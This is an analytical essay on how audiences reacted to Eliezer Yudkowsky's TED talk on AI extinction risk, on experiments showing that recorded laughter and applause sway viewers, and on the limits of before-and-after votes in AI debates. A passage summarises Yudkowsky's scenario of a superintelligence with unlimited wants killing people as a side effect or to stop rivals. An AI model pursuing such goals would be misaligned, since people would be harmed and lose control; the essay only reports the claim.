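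The different releases could also explain some of the disagreement about the laughter. Some viewers described the audience after watching the early upload, while others commented on a later transcript, when the official video may have been available. The level of the hall microphones may also have differed between versions, so the same laugh might have sounded thin in one and fuller in another. A comparison of the versions would need to check whether the same laughs are present before comparing how loud they are.

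### Where were the jokes?

Yudkowsky delivered his script of about 1,000 words in under six minutes, or roughly 175 words a minute including pauses and laughter. At that speed, he would have had to cut about 50 words to leave the 17 seconds or so that Harris left around his seven captioned laughs.

Yudkowsky's script contains several jokes. In the first, he asks how fast AI is moving and gives his own late invitation as the answer. He ends a real TED talk with "Thank you for coming to my brief TED talk," which plays on a phrase that people use online to end a rant.

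Much of the humour between those lines is drier. He describes AI systems as enormous grids of numbers that engineers nudge until they "inexplicably start working". He doesn't expect an attack by robot armies with glowing red eyes, which he says could at least make a fun movie. He also imitates a scientist saying "ha-ha, whoops" after a failed experiment.

The viewers who discussed the laughter did not list the lines that prompted it, so the table shows places to check in the video where laughter is unconfirmed.

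| Line in the talk | Possible reason to laugh | What a laugh there would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| He was only told on Friday | An unexpected answer to his own question | The audience recognised a joke; he had not yet mentioned any danger |
| AI systems "inexplicably start working" | An unflattering account of prestigious engineering | Amusement at AI developers, and perhaps agreement that they don't understand their systems |
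| Robot armies and a fun movie | Mockery of science fiction | The audience recognised the film cliché |
| "Ha-ha, whoops" | An impression of a careless scientist | Amusement at the scientist |
| If we try this in real life, we all die | No obvious joke | Disbelief or discomfort |
| He expects that "we all just die" | Perhaps the casual word "just" | Disbelief, discomfort or a mistaken belief that he was joking |
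| Thanks for coming | The online catchphrase | The audience recognised a joke or was relieved that the talk was over |

Some of the jokes come within seconds of claims about death. Right after the joke about robot armies, Yudkowsky says that a smarter and uncaring entity would work out how to kill us "quickly and reliably, and then kill us". At his average speaking speed, he would have finished that sentence less than ten seconds after the word "movie" in the joke. About 13 seconds separate the joke about the careless scientist from the statement that everyone is already dead.

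A viewer who remembers people laughing "when he said we would all die" could easily be remembering a laugh that began at the previous joke, especially if Yudkowsky talked over the end of it. To check, someone would need to note the exact word on which each laugh starts.

His sentence about being killed is also hard to classify. "And then kill us" adds almost no information, and a comedian could use that kind of flat repetition as a punchline. Someone who laughed there might have been responding to its rhythm rather than to the idea that AI could kill people.

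In the talk, Yudkowsky complained that some leaders of AI development had spent a decade joking about the possibility that superintelligence would kill everyone, without denying it. His own jokes mostly mock the engineers, the films and his situation. He could consistently make those jokes and still object when the people building the technology joke about its victims, but an audience hearing both his jokes and his complaint within six minutes might have been unsure when it was all right to laugh.

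### The laugh in the question session

One laugh fairly clearly came from the stupid face Yudkowsky pulled after agreeing that AIs would be smarter than him. The host replied that he had been asking why AIs would want to harm people when they lack human feelings such as envy and anger, not whether they would be smarter. Yudkowsky had answered an easier question and made fun of himself in the process. The audience could laugh at that without having any opinion about superintelligence.

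His next answer was much grimmer. He said an AI might want something without limit, such as "tiny molecular squiggles", and use up more and more material to get it. People might die as a side effect, he said, or because the AI wanted to stop them building a rival, or because it used up the Earth's chemical energy.

The viewer who noted the laugh at Yudkowsky's face noted none during this answer. This is the closest thing in the written record to a direct comparison of reactions to a joke and to a claim about extinction, since the audience and note-taker were the same. It suggests that people were laughing at the joke, though the viewer's notes are sparse.

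### Nervous, incredulous or amused?

Several viewers thought the audience was uncomfortable. One heard "nervous titters" and thought of Max Frisch's play *The Fire Raisers*, in which a householder gives lodging to arsonists and refuses to recognise what they are. Another argued that people laugh at worries they can no longer ignore but don't want to act on, because laughing reassures them that the idea is ridiculous and they are safe.

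We can't tell from the sound of the laughter alone why the audience laughed. Research on laughter gives little support to the idea that fear by itself makes an audience laugh. The thin laughter could also have come from people who recognised a joke but weren't sure Yudkowsky had meant it, especially when he kept talking.

Reporters at the same conference also described the response to an obvious joke as "nervous". Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TED's head, Chris Anderson, that his company had feared people would use its technology to spread misinformation and tip elections, but that the most common misuse was "generating Viagra spam". According to MediaPost, the audience "laughed nervously". Brockman had set up a serious danger and then replaced it with a silly one, as Harris did with Justin Bieber. The audience may also have been nervous, since Anderson had just called the technology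 "really scary", but the joke is enough to explain the laughter.

Other viewers of Yudkowsky's talk heard the laughter as incredulous. One wondered whether it showed too great a distance between the speaker and his audience. Someone replied that the talk assumed too much knowledge and moved too quickly between steps, which left people doubtful.

The script gives some support to that criticism. In his six minutes, Yudkowsky predicted that a superintelligence would not want what humans want and would kill us, but he didn't explain why an AI with strange goals would kill us. He gave his explanation, about unlimited wants and limited resources, only in the question session, after the host asked for it. A listener who heard the prediction without that explanation had a reason to find it far-fetched.

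But even if a gap in the argument gave people a reason to be sceptical, that doesn't show they laughed because of it. Neither viewer pointed to a laugh that followed a serious claim with no joke nearby.

A third group thought the audience had simply laughed at jokes. One viewer said that the laughs came where a normal TED speaker would have cued them, and that Yudkowsky had no time to practise pausing for them. Without a pause, the audience laughs over the next sentence, which may be about death, then stops abruptly to hear the speaker. On a recording, an ordinary laugh could therefore sound inappropriate and nervous.

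The best explanation of most of the laughter is that people found Yudkowsky's lines funny. This fits the number of jokes in the script, how fast he spoke and the one laugh with a known cause. It doesn't rule out unease, because someone can find a line funny and also be frightened by the subject. Disbelief has the least direct evidence, although in a hall that size some people were surely laughing because they thought he was absurd.

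Most of these interpretations come from people who already knew Yudkowsky's work, and many shared his fears. Someone who expects to die from AI may find any laughter during a talk about it painful. One viewer said that sharing such a fear in front of people who laugh "sounds awful". Sympathetic viewers could therefore be too quick to hear mockery or denial in laughter that was only a response to a joke.

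### What did the standing ovation mean?

The audience applauded after the closing line. One viewer reported a "pretty enthusiastic" standing ovation, while another said more cautiously that most people applauded and many stood.

One viewer was disturbed that an audience clapped so warmly for a warning of disaster. Another replied that people were applauding Yudkowsky for trying to save humanity, and found this hopeful. A third thought the audience was responding to his sincerity. He was blunt and visibly emotional, he didn't seem to be trying to impress anyone, and he fit the familiar figure of the scientist warning of catastrophe.

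Yudkowsky said several things that would make a speaker seem sincere. He said that he had worked on the problem for two decades and believed he had failed. He called his proposal his "best bad take" and admitted that he had no realistic plan. An audience that hears a man say such things about his life's work may well want to be kind to him, whether or not it thinks he is right.

Support for his views would also explain the ovation. Both explanations could be true, even of the same person, and we can't distinguish them from the applause. Yudkowsky finished describing the ban about half a minute before the end, then spoke of his duty to warn people and his hope that humanity might decide to live. The applause came after all of this and a joke, so it can't be taken as support for destroying data centres in particular.

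The host plainly didn't treat the ovation as an endorsement. A few minutes later, he told Yudkowsky that some people in AI worried he could be "a very destructive figure", and asked where he would draw the line. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted states to act through international agreements, which in his view ultimately rest on force. He had not proposed that individuals use violence, and said the decisive argument against it was that it wouldn't work. The host ended by noting that many other people also wanted some kind of international response, a much milder position than Yudkowsky's proposal.

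The significance of the ovation also depends on how many other speakers received one that week. If only three speakers did, it would show that Yudkowsky affected people unusually strongly, but if half of them did, it would show little more than that his talk was successful. Standing can also spread because people who stay seated can no longer see the stage.

### An attendee's account

Tim Leberecht, who attended the conference, described a different reaction. In *We Are All Going to Die, Thanks to AI* (2023), he writes that Yudkowsky delivered his message to the "astonished faces" of 1,800 attendees, many of whom firmly believed that technology makes the world better. The theme of that year's conference was "Possibility".

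Leberecht was at the conference, but he could have seen only the people next to him and perhaps some in other rows. The figure of 1,800 is the conference's attendance, and his phrase is probably a general impression of an optimistic audience hearing that they were going to die.

Astonishment is also compatible with every explanation of the laughter. People can be astonished because they believe a warning, because they think it is mad, or because they didn't expect to hear it at TED. Leberecht mentions neither laughter nor an ovation, though the recording preserves both, so the laughter evidently wasn't what he most wanted to tell his readers.

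Leberecht's account shows what one listener took away. He quotes Yudkowsky as declaring, "We're all going to die." In the transcript, Yudkowsky says this will happen if we actually try to build superintelligence. He did say shortly afterwards that he expected everyone to die, so Leberecht's version fairly reflects Yudkowsky's mood, but it leaves out the condition, which gave people something to prevent.

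Leberecht thought Yudkowsky seemed to be already grieving, while the people promoting AI seemed casual in their concern and not especially trustworthy. This is some evidence that sincerity counted in Yudkowsky's favour, though it comes from one person.

The audience also showed emotion about other subjects. At the start of the conference, the conductor Benjamin Zander had people sing Beethoven's *Ode to Joy* in German several times, until Leberecht saw smiles and tears around him. Alua Arthur, who works with dying people, reminded the audience that "we are all dying" in a talk that Leberecht called rapturous. Strong displays of feeling were normal at the conference, so a warm response to an emotional speaker like Yudkowsky is weaker evidence that the audience accepted his predictions.

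### Excited and scared

The TED audience also answered two rough polls by show of hands. According to Axios, most people raised their hands on Tuesday 18 April when asked whether they were excited by AI, and most also did when asked if they were scared. Axios did not name the person who asked.

If both groups were majorities, some people must have raised their hands twice, but the overlap could have been small or large because "most" could mean 55 percent or 80 percent. If 55 percent of the audience said yes to each question, as few as 10 percent might have said yes to both. With 80 percent for each, the overlap would be at least 60 percent.

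The poll also can't show how Yudkowsky's talk affected the audience. Axios mentions AI talks on Monday and the poll on Tuesday, but doesn't say whether he spoke before or after the poll. Even if he spoke first, there was no earlier poll to compare it with.

"Scared" also did not have to mean scared of extinction. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, spoke at the conference about AI in warfare and disinformation. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said that even the latest language models badly lacked common sense and human values. Someone who worried about either problem could honestly have raised a hand while thinking Yudkowsky was wrong about everything. Saying yes to both questions was also easy to do in public, since Brockman himself said that OpenAI felt both excited and concerned.

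The second poll did not include that option. The day after Yudkowsky's talk, the host of a private dinner about AI asked around 150 guests to raise their hands if they were "only concerned". Leberecht saw one hand go up, that of the man sitting next to him. When the host asked who was "only excited", half the room raised their hands.

Taken literally, those answers mean that at most half the guests had any concern about AI, while most of the main audience had said they were scared. The dinner may have attracted more people who worked in AI or invested in it. Some guests may also have heard "only excited" as "mainly excited", or not wanted to be the only pessimist at a party. Still, if many of these guests had watched Yudkowsky the day before, a large share of them were willing to say in public that they had no worries even after hearing his warning.

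The dinner poll affected at least one person. After seeing how many hands went up for "only excited", Leberecht told his neighbour that he was now only concerned, too.

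## Does a recorded audience sway people who watch later?

Leberecht changed his answer after watching other guests raise their hands, but most people watch these talks on a screen, where they hear the audience's recorded laughter and applause. In experiments, recorded or displayed audience reactions have changed how people rate speakers and jokes, and in one case whom they wanted as prime minister. It is less clear that such reactions would change anyone's estimate of the danger from AI, because in most of the experiments researchers asked participants how well someone performed, not whether a claim was true.

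### Applause as a shortcut

In 1987, Danny Axsom, Suzanne Yates and Shelly Chaiken ran one of the few experiments that measured opinions on an issue. According to *Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response*, they compared two recorded audiences for a message about imprisonment and probation. One applauded and cheered enthusiastically, while the other clapped politely, with occasional derisive cries. The audience's response influenced listeners' views on the policy. Because the recordings differed in both enthusiasm and heckling, the comparison can't show whether the cheers made the message more persuasive or the heckles made it less so.

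The researchers suggested that listeners may use a "simple consensus heuristic", reasoning that if other people think a message is correct, it probably is. This idea is part of a theory that people respond to persuasion through either systematic processing, in which they weigh the arguments, or heuristic processing, in which they save effort by relying on a simple rule, such as trusting experts. Chaiken listed the audience's reaction among the cues that can trigger such a rule, along with the speaker's likability and the length of the message.

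The theory predicts that these cues matter most to people with little stake in the subject. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken, 1980), participants read a message containing either two or six arguments, from a likable or an unlikable communicator. Some expected to discuss the topic at a later session, which gave them a reason to think about it. Six arguments persuaded these participants more than two did, and the communicator's likability made no difference. Participants who expected to discuss a different topic were swayed by likability instead. If audience reactions work the same way, they should have the most effect on someone half-watching a TED talk and the least on someone who expects to discuss it later.

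Viewers with a high stake may still be swayed by the audience, however. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) explain in *Persuasion by a Single Route* that the theory also allows personal relevance to make people search harder for shortcuts. Under a rival two-route theory, a cue can help people decide whether a message deserves their attention when they are unsure. In one experiment the paper describes, an attractive source led people to examine the arguments more carefully, which increased agreement when the arguments were strong and reduced it when they were weak. Loud applause could likewise lead a viewer to think harder about Harris's three assumptions and end up less convinced.

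Kruglanski and Thompson doubt that persuasion involves two separate processes. They treat arguments and cues as different kinds of evidence, which people use in the same way to reach a conclusion. On this view, paying attention to an audience can be sensible, particularly for a viewer who can't judge the technical claims.

People also seem fairly careful about which audiences they trust. In *Evaluating Arguments From the Reaction of the Audience*, Mercier and Strickland (2012) asked 491 people recruited online to judge unseen arguments from short descriptions of how others had reacted. When a listener had disagreed with the speaker and then found the argument convincing, 96 percent of participants said the argument was probably good. When the listener had agreed all along, only 36 percent did, and 53 percent said they couldn't tell.

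Participants also considered expertise. When told that a physicist had convinced a layman but not a second physicist, who thought of counterarguments, 53 percent judged the argument poor and 15 percent judged it good. Viewers who reasoned like this would give little weight to an ovation from people who already feared AI, or from a lay audience when experts disagreed. But participants knew who was convinced, while someone watching a TED talk has to guess from the applause and usually knows little about what the audience believed beforehand.

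### What happens when researchers alter the reactions to a debate?

Election debates have provided more realistic tests. *Social Influence on Political Judgments* (Fein, Goethals and Kugler, 2007) reports four experiments. In two of them, some participants watched an intact presidential debate, while others watched a version with either the candidates' one-liners or the audience's reactions to them removed. Without the laughter and applause, viewers did not find Ronald Reagan's one-liners particularly noteworthy. *The Unbearable Lightness of Debating*, a later chapter by two of the same researchers, concludes that televised audiences "markedly" influence how viewers judge a candidate's performance.

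In another of the four experiments, students in groups of 15 to 20 watched parts of the second 1984 debate between Reagan and Walter Mondale and turned handheld dials to record their opinions. A line graph on the screen supposedly showed the group's average, but the researchers had programmed it to favour one candidate. Students thought the candidate favoured by the line they saw had performed better.

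Broadcasters were already showing similar lines on screen. During one 2008 debate, CNN showed about 9.2 million viewers the reactions of 25 undecided voters in Ohio, according to SMU's *When Your Political Opinion Isn't Yours Alone*.

Davis, Bowers and Memon (2011), in *Social Influence in Televised Election Debates*, tested the effect of displayed audience reactions during a live broadcast. They randomly assigned 150 students to two lecture theatres to watch the last debate of the 2010 British election campaign. Both groups saw a line that supposedly showed the reactions of undecided voters, but Davis was controlling it from his office. The line favoured the prime minister, Gordon Brown, in one room and the Liberal Democrat leader, Nick Clegg, in the other. When the favoured candidate was speaking, software made the line's rises 25 percent steeper and its falls 25 percent shallower, and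 it did the reverse for his opponents.

| Who won the debate? | Line favouring Brown | Line favouring Clegg |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | 47% | 9% |
| Clegg | 35% | 79% |
| David Cameron | 13% | 4% |

The share of viewers who chose Brown as the winner differed by 38 percentage points between the two rooms, and the share who chose Clegg differed by 44. Few viewers in either room chose Cameron, whom respondents to larger polls widely judged the winner. The line was biased against him in both rooms. The pattern held among students who said they disagreed with the line and among those who didn't suspect any manipulation.

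Deciding who won is partly a judgement about how other people reacted, so a viewer could reasonably treat the line as evidence. More strikingly, the line also affected whom students wanted as prime minister, even among those who had named a favourite before the debate. Davis and colleagues conclude that the line influenced voting intentions as well, but their evidence for this is weaker because they asked students how much the debate would influence their vote, which doesn't separate the effect of the line from that of the debate.

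The experiment also had only one room for each version. If a few students in the Clegg room groaned whenever Brown spoke, they could have influenced their neighbours and widened the gap. Ruling this out would require several rooms per version, or people watching alone.

Negative audience reactions may influence later viewers more than positive ones do. Davis and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people watched clips from the German version of *Pop Idol* with a positive, neutral or negative graph of supposed audience opinion. The negative graph lowered their enjoyment and their ratings of the singers, but the positive graph didn't raise either compared with the neutral one. If the same is true of talks, awkward laughter could hurt Yudkowsky with online viewers more than a standing ovation helps him.

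Unlike these experiments, *Candidate Performance and Observable Audience Response* (2018) tried to separate laughter from applause in the first Clinton–Trump debate. Its 362 student viewers, spread over seven rooms, mostly reacted by laughing, and they reacted more strongly when the studio audience was also reacting. This could be because the recorded laughter was contagious, or because both audiences found the same lines funny. More than half of the students' reactions came when the studio audience made no sound, so they didn't need a cue to react.

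In a separate part of that study, 34 residents of west Texas used dials to show how much they liked whichever candidate was speaking. The researchers compared ratings from the ten seconds before each studio audience reaction with ratings from the five seconds after it began. Ratings rose more after applause than after laughter, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the studio audience applauded Hillary Clinton, Democrats and independents rated her higher, while Republicans rated her lower. After laughter, changes in ratings did not differ significantly by party.

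This study had no version with the applause removed, so Republicans may have disliked what Clinton had just said rather than the clapping. But if applause itself can divide viewers, cheers for a proposed ban on AI training could please those who already want one and irritate everyone else.

### Whose laughter is it?

Viewers may also care who is laughing. In *It's not funny if they're laughing*, Platow, Haslam and colleagues (2005) played people comedy with or without recorded laughter and varied whether the laughter seemed to come from the listener's own group. Participants laughed more and rated the material more favourably when they thought their own group was laughing, but not when they thought another group was.

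A viewer who sees the TED audience as people like themselves might therefore find Harris funnier than one who sees a hall full of rich technology enthusiasts. The video's label could matter too, since some viewers of Yudkowsky's talk thought the audience was at a TEDx event in India.

Researchers have since found that laughter can make even very bad jokes seem funnier. In a 2019 experiment by Qing Cai, Sinead Chen, Sarah White and Sophie Scott, one group rated recorded jokes without laughter and other people rated the same jokes with it, according to KGOU. Smithsonian Magazine reported that posed laughter raised the ratings by about 10 percent and spontaneous laughter by 15 to 20 percent. Inverse reported a sample of 48 neurotypical and 24 autistic adults, and the effect was similar in both groups.

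Scott explained that the jokes had to be bad because excellent ones might have left no room for improvement. The percentages may therefore overstate how much laughter would help a line that is already funny.

Later results are mixed. In *Mapping the differential impact of spontaneous and conversational laughter* (Cai, Lavan and colleagues, 2024), 48 people rated funny words on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.34 with spontaneous laughter and 3.27 with the more controlled kind people use in conversation, so the type of laughter made very little difference. The same words had averaged 3.31 when 58 other people rated them without laughter, so laughter seems to have added almost nothing. This comparison is rough, because the ratings came from different people and those in the main study had already heard the words once in a brain scanner. The benefit was clearer in *Laughter regulation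 in solitary and social contexts varies across emotion regulation strategies* (2025), where participants rated jokes followed by laughter as funnier than jokes followed by neutral feedback. The effect was about the same size when they were trying to suppress their own response.

Viewers can find a speaker funnier without coming to believe that AI could kill everyone. If Harris is right that people enjoy the subject too much to be frightened, added laughter might even make viewers like him more and worry less.

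### How could someone test this with an AI risk talk?

None of the experiments described here used a talk about AI risk, and their results don't clearly predict how a recorded audience would affect people watching one. Davis and colleagues note that other people's opinions tend to have more influence when a question is uncertain and less when the answer matters to the person judging. Whether AI will cause human extinction is both highly uncertain and extremely important, so these two tendencies point in opposite directions.

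A direct test would randomly assign people to watch one of several versions of the same talk, each person alone. Harris's talk is a good candidate because he pauses around most of the laughter, which makes the sound easier to edit. Ideally, TED would supply the separate recordings from his headset and the microphones in the hall.

Muting the audience would make the Bieber joke seem to fail, because Harris stops speaking for about 4.5 seconds around the first captioned laugh. Researchers who wanted viewers to hear no audience would instead have them hear an unresponsive one. A further version with shorter pauses would help separate the effect of removing the laughter from the effect of the silence.

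| Version of the talk | Change to the sound | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | How do people respond to the released video? |
| Muted, pauses kept | Remove all laughter and applause | Does an apparently unresponsive audience hurt the speaker? |
| Muted, pauses shortened | Remove reactions and most of the waiting | What difference does having an audience make? |
| Warmer audience | Add fuller laughter and longer applause | Does enthusiasm make the warning more persuasive? |
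| Misplaced laughter | Move laughs from jokes to warnings | Does apparent ridicule make the danger seem less likely? |

The researchers would also have to remove shots of the audience laughing or clapping, and replace shots of Harris waiting wherever they shortened a pause. For the last version, they could put a brief laugh in the 1.2-second gap after he says that a slight difference in goals could destroy us. This would test the worry that some of Yudkowsky's online viewers had about laughter during his talk, without relying on anyone's memory of when the audience laughed.

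After the talk, participants would estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction this century. They would then say how worried they are, which policies they support, and how much they liked and trusted Harris. The researchers should also ask what share of the audience in the hall seemed to agree with him. If people use applause as a sign of consensus, the warmer version should raise their estimate of that share. If it raises only their liking for Harris, a different explanation is more likely.

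To test whether involvement matters, the researchers could use Chaiken's method and tell half the participants that they will discuss AI risk afterwards. If the consensus explanation is right, the audience will influence these participants less than the others.

The study would need about 400 participants per version, or 2,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of one-fifth of a standard deviation between any two versions. If estimates of extinction risk had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that would be a difference of 4 points. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 1,600 people per version. Testing whether involvement changes the effect would take still more, because it would mean comparing two differences, each with its own margin of error.

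A follow-up a month later would show whether any change lasted. Under the two-route theory described by Kruglanski and Thompson, opinions based on cues should fade sooner than those based on careful thought. Davis and colleagues couldn't check this because research ethics required them to reveal the fake line straight after the debate. Versions with misplaced or exaggerated laughter would raise the same problem, but researchers could more easily justify waiting to debrief people who had watched the original or a muted version.

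## How well do before-and-after votes measure persuasion in AI debates?

Many organisers of public debates ask the audience the same question before and after the speeches, but they rarely run controlled experiments. These votes usually take place in Oxford-style debates between two teams. The best-studied series comes from Intelligence Squared US, a New York organisation since renamed Open to Debate. *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates* (Zhang, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) describes the format. Each speaker has seven minutes to open, the teams then argue and take questions for about half an hour, and each speaker has two minutes to close. The audience votes for, against or undecided before the first speech and again after the last.

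The side whose share of the vote grows more wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it. In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater, a program that builds speeches from newspaper articles, argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a champion human debater. According to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019), opposition to subsidies rose from 13 to 30 percent, so Natarajan won, although 62 percent of the audience still supported them, down from 79 percent.

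### The 2016 vote on the promise of AI

On 9 March 2016, Intelligence Squared US put the motion "Don't Trust the Promise of Artificial Intelligence" to an audience at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in New York. Andrew Keen, an internet entrepreneur and critic of the technology industry, argued for the motion with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. The sociologist James Hughes and the biotechnology executive Martine Rothblatt argued against it.

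According to the organiser's transcript, published by Open to Debate, support for the motion, which Keen and Lanier defended, rose 29 points, from 30 to 59 percent. Opposition fell 11 points, from 41 to 30 percent, and the undecided share fell from 29 to 11 percent.

Keen and Lanier won the debate without warning of extinction, and the motion was not about it. Keen worried about jobs and about a few companies owning the technology. Lanier, who builds AI systems, objected to the mythology around them. He argued that if a drone kills the wrong people, it makes no difference whether an intelligent algorithm chose badly or the machine malfunctioned. He also begged the audience to stop thinking about evil machines from Hollywood films. Someone he convinced could have voted for the motion and become less worried about superintelligence.

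Online voters rejected the motion, but 66 percent of the people in the hall who took a side at the end supported it. Matsakis (2016), in *How to Turn NPR Fans Into Artificial Intelligence Cynics*, an article for Vice, reported 57 online votes for the motion (40 percent) and 87 against (60 percent).

The two results don't contradict each other, because the online figures have no opening vote to compare them with. The online voters may have started out much more favourable to AI and still moved towards Keen and Lanier. It is also unclear how many of them watched the whole debate. The online poll had only 144 votes, so 16 people choosing differently would have reversed its majority.

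### Where did the 29 points come from?

The vote totals don't show how much of the 29-point gain came from undecided voters and how much came from former opponents. The undecided share fell by 18 points, so the simplest explanation is that undecided voters supplied at most 18 points and former opponents supplied the rest. But some people may have become undecided during the debate, and some undecided people may have joined the losing side. Each column below starts and ends with the published figures.

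| Movement per 100 voters | Simplest explanation | Whole gain from undecided voters | Whole gain from opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided to for | 18 | 29 | 0 |
| Against to for | 11 | 0 | 29 |
| Against to undecided | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Undecided to against | 0 | 0 | 18 |

If the same people voted sincerely both times, the totals imply that at least 29 in every 100 switched to supporting the motion and at least 11 stopped opposing it. Matsakis switched from opposing the motion to supporting it, so she counts towards both figures. The organisers could settle how many people changed their votes by publishing how each group of first-round voters answered in the second round.

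### What else can produce a swing?

Undecided voters can decide a debate even if nobody who arrived with an opinion changes it. Suppose an audience of 100 starts with 40 people on each side and 20 undecided, and the undecided split 15 to 5. The side that gained 15 wins without converting any opponents. Zhang and colleagues describe a debate about whether millennials "stand a chance" in which one side gained 20 points and the other gained 5, so the undecided share must have fallen by 25 points. Helping people make up their minds is a real effect, but it's usually easier than changing a settled opinion.

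A side that starts with more support has fewer people left to win over. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021), in *An autonomous debating system*, point out that Project Debater could gain at most 21 percentage points in the preschool debate, while Natarajan could gain up to 87. In a hypothetical audience of 100 split 90 to 10, the larger side might convert 4 of its 10 opponents and lose 6 of its 90 supporters. It would have persuaded 40 percent of its opponents, while the smaller side persuaded about 7 percent, but it would still lose the debate because its support would fall from 90 to 88.

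Large majorities also tend to shrink when the two teams are equally persuasive. If an audience of 100 splits 80 to 20 and a tenth of each camp changes sides, 8 people leave the majority and 2 join it. The new split is 74 to 26, and the minority wins because it gained votes. Random wavering or pressing the wrong key would have the same effect.

This drift probably doesn't explain all of Natarajan's win. Leaving undecided voters aside, drift alone would produce a 17-point fall only if about 26 percent of each camp changed sides. That much switching is possible, but it seems more likely that Natarajan won over a larger share of his opponents than the program won over of its opponents.

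### Did people understand what they were voting on?

The wording of the 2016 motion may have inflated the swing in its vote. People who distrusted AI had to vote for a sentence beginning with "Don't". An audience member wrote on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that this confused people, and suggested that some who distrusted AI first voted against the motion by mistake and then voted for it at the end.

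If 10 people in every 100 had done this, the true opening figures would have been 40 percent for, 31 against and 29 undecided. Keen and Lanier would have gained 19 points instead of 29, and their opponents would have lost only one. The writer preferred the losing side's arguments, and Hughes ran the institute, so the writer had reason to doubt the result. But the transcript supports the basic complaint. The moderator, John Donvan, warned people about the negative before the first vote and again told them to be very careful before the second. By then he could also point to the team that each key stood for, so mistakes were probably more common in the first vote.

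People may also have understood the motion differently by the end. Rothblatt defined the promise of AI as replicating the human mind, and Keen said in his closing speech that "we're not debating AI" but the other team's ideology. Someone could therefore have switched sides without changing what they expected from AI. For example, they might have opposed the motion at the start because they expected AI to improve medicine, then supported it because they didn't believe software would let people live forever.

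Donvan introduced the second vote as a chance to learn "which side you feel has argued the best", then asked people to vote on the motion again, which is a different question. If 5 people in 100 still trusted AI but voted for Keen and Lanier's side because they thought it had argued better, they would have added five percentage points to the winners' swing.

IBM separately asked its audiences which side had done more to enrich their knowledge. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim says the program scored significantly higher than its human opponents on this question in almost all their debates. People can evidently learn more from one side but be persuaded by the other, and the swing in votes measures only persuasion.

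### Strategic voting and missing voters

The scoring rule gives each side's supporters a reason to lie in the first vote. Suppose 100 people are evenly divided and nobody changes their mind, but five opponents of the motion falsely vote for it at first. The opening vote is 55 to 45 and the closing vote is 50 to 50. The opponents win because they gained five points and the other side lost five, a ten-point difference created by five false votes.

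Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between the two sides was under ten points in 30 percent of the Intelligence Squared US debates they studied. Strategic voting by 5 percent of the audience could have reversed the result in any of those debates.

At the Soho Forum, another New York debate series, the side opposing the motion in a December debate published a Substack post proposing that people game the vote, according to *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results*. That side won by 2.43 percentage points. Strategic voting by about 1.2 percent of the audience, or five people in a hall of 400, would have been enough to produce that margin. Epstein, the forum's director, had no evidence that the post made a difference, but the forum labelled the result "open to question" on its website.

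Epstein argues that strategic voters usually cancel out because both sides have some. That is plausible when people act on their own, but less so when one team asks its supporters to vote strategically. He also treats any margin below five points as a tie, which would apply to 14 of the forum's first 60 debates. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but a well-organised group could shift the result by more than five points.

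A swing can also appear because different people vote each time. If 60 people support a motion and 40 oppose it, but 20 supporters leave before the closing vote, support falls from 60 to 50 percent without anyone changing their mind. The Soho Forum guards against this with an app that counts only people who vote both times, and Epstein says it has to reject one-time votes fairly often. The problem was especially serious at the 2023 Munk Debate. Munk Debates (2023) reported a 3 percent change, but according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system failed and the organisers collected the second vote by email.

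### Why ask twice at all?

Despite these faults, comparing votes from before and after a debate shows which way the audience moved, which a single vote can't. An audience that ends a debate 80 percent in favour of AI may have been 90 percent in favour when it arrived, or 60 percent. Because the audience chose to attend, either vote is a poor substitute for a national survey, but the two together can still show a change among the people who came.

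If the same 200 people sincerely answer the same clear question before and after a debate, and support rises from 80 to 100, at least 20 people must have changed their answer. More may have changed, for example if 35 people moved to support and 15 moved away from it. The two votes measure the net change, and the objections about undecided voters and ceilings don't affect that measurement. Those objections matter when someone uses the swing to decide which team argued better. Slonim, whose own paper lists the method's limitations, still told Scientific American that two votes were "a reasonable measure".

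The net change between the two votes combines the effects of the arguments, jokes, the speakers' likability and the moderator's questions, and the votes can't separate them. A vote taken minutes after the closing speeches also doesn't show whether anyone still holds their new opinion a month later.

### What do winning sides do differently?

Two groups of researchers have looked for patterns in the Intelligence Squared US transcripts. Zhang and colleagues studied 108 debates held between September 2006 and September 2015. They identified the 20 words that most distinguished each side's opening speeches from the other side's, then measured how much each side used its own 20 words and its opponents' during the discussion.

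Both teams talked less about their own points once the discussion began. Eventual winners cut back slightly more, but that difference could easily have been chance. A clearer difference was that winners took up more of their opponents' words than losers did, counting words that one team introduced during the discussion and the other then used at least twice. There were about ten such words per debate.

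When debaters took up their opponents' points, they mostly did so to disagree. In a sample of 50 cases, annotators judged that they were challenging the point in 26 and supporting it in 7. The rest were unclear or didn't involve a single shared idea. In the millennials debate, for example, one side said that young people, as "digital natives", had a special understanding of social media. The other side replied that members of Generation X had founded the companies that made young people digital natives.

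Keen did something similar in the 2016 debate, which took place after this set of debates ended. In his closing speech, he quoted Rothblatt's remark that people value nothing more than other people, and agreed with it. He then argued that people love one another for their complexity, so her confidence about copying a human mind was a dangerous fantasy. This is the kind of engagement that Zhang and colleagues associate with winning, though we can't tell from one example whether it won votes.

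Winners also received more laughter during the discussion and more applause during the closing speeches, although the two sides got similar reactions during the opening speeches. A model that used only these reactions picked the winner 60 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the best model based on how the teams used each other's points and 50 percent for guessing. The gap between the two models amounts to about five debates, so neither was clearly better.

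The moderator prompted some of the applause in these transcripts. At the 2016 debate, Donvan told the audience he would sometimes ask for "spontaneous applause" for the podcast and showed them the gesture he would use. He encouraged people to clap for points they liked but discouraged booing and hissing, and said the most negative reaction he would be comfortable with was something like a sardonic chuckle. The transcript therefore contains applause on request and little open disapproval. It also marks laughter after a host asks people to thank the sponsors, when the audience was probably applauding.

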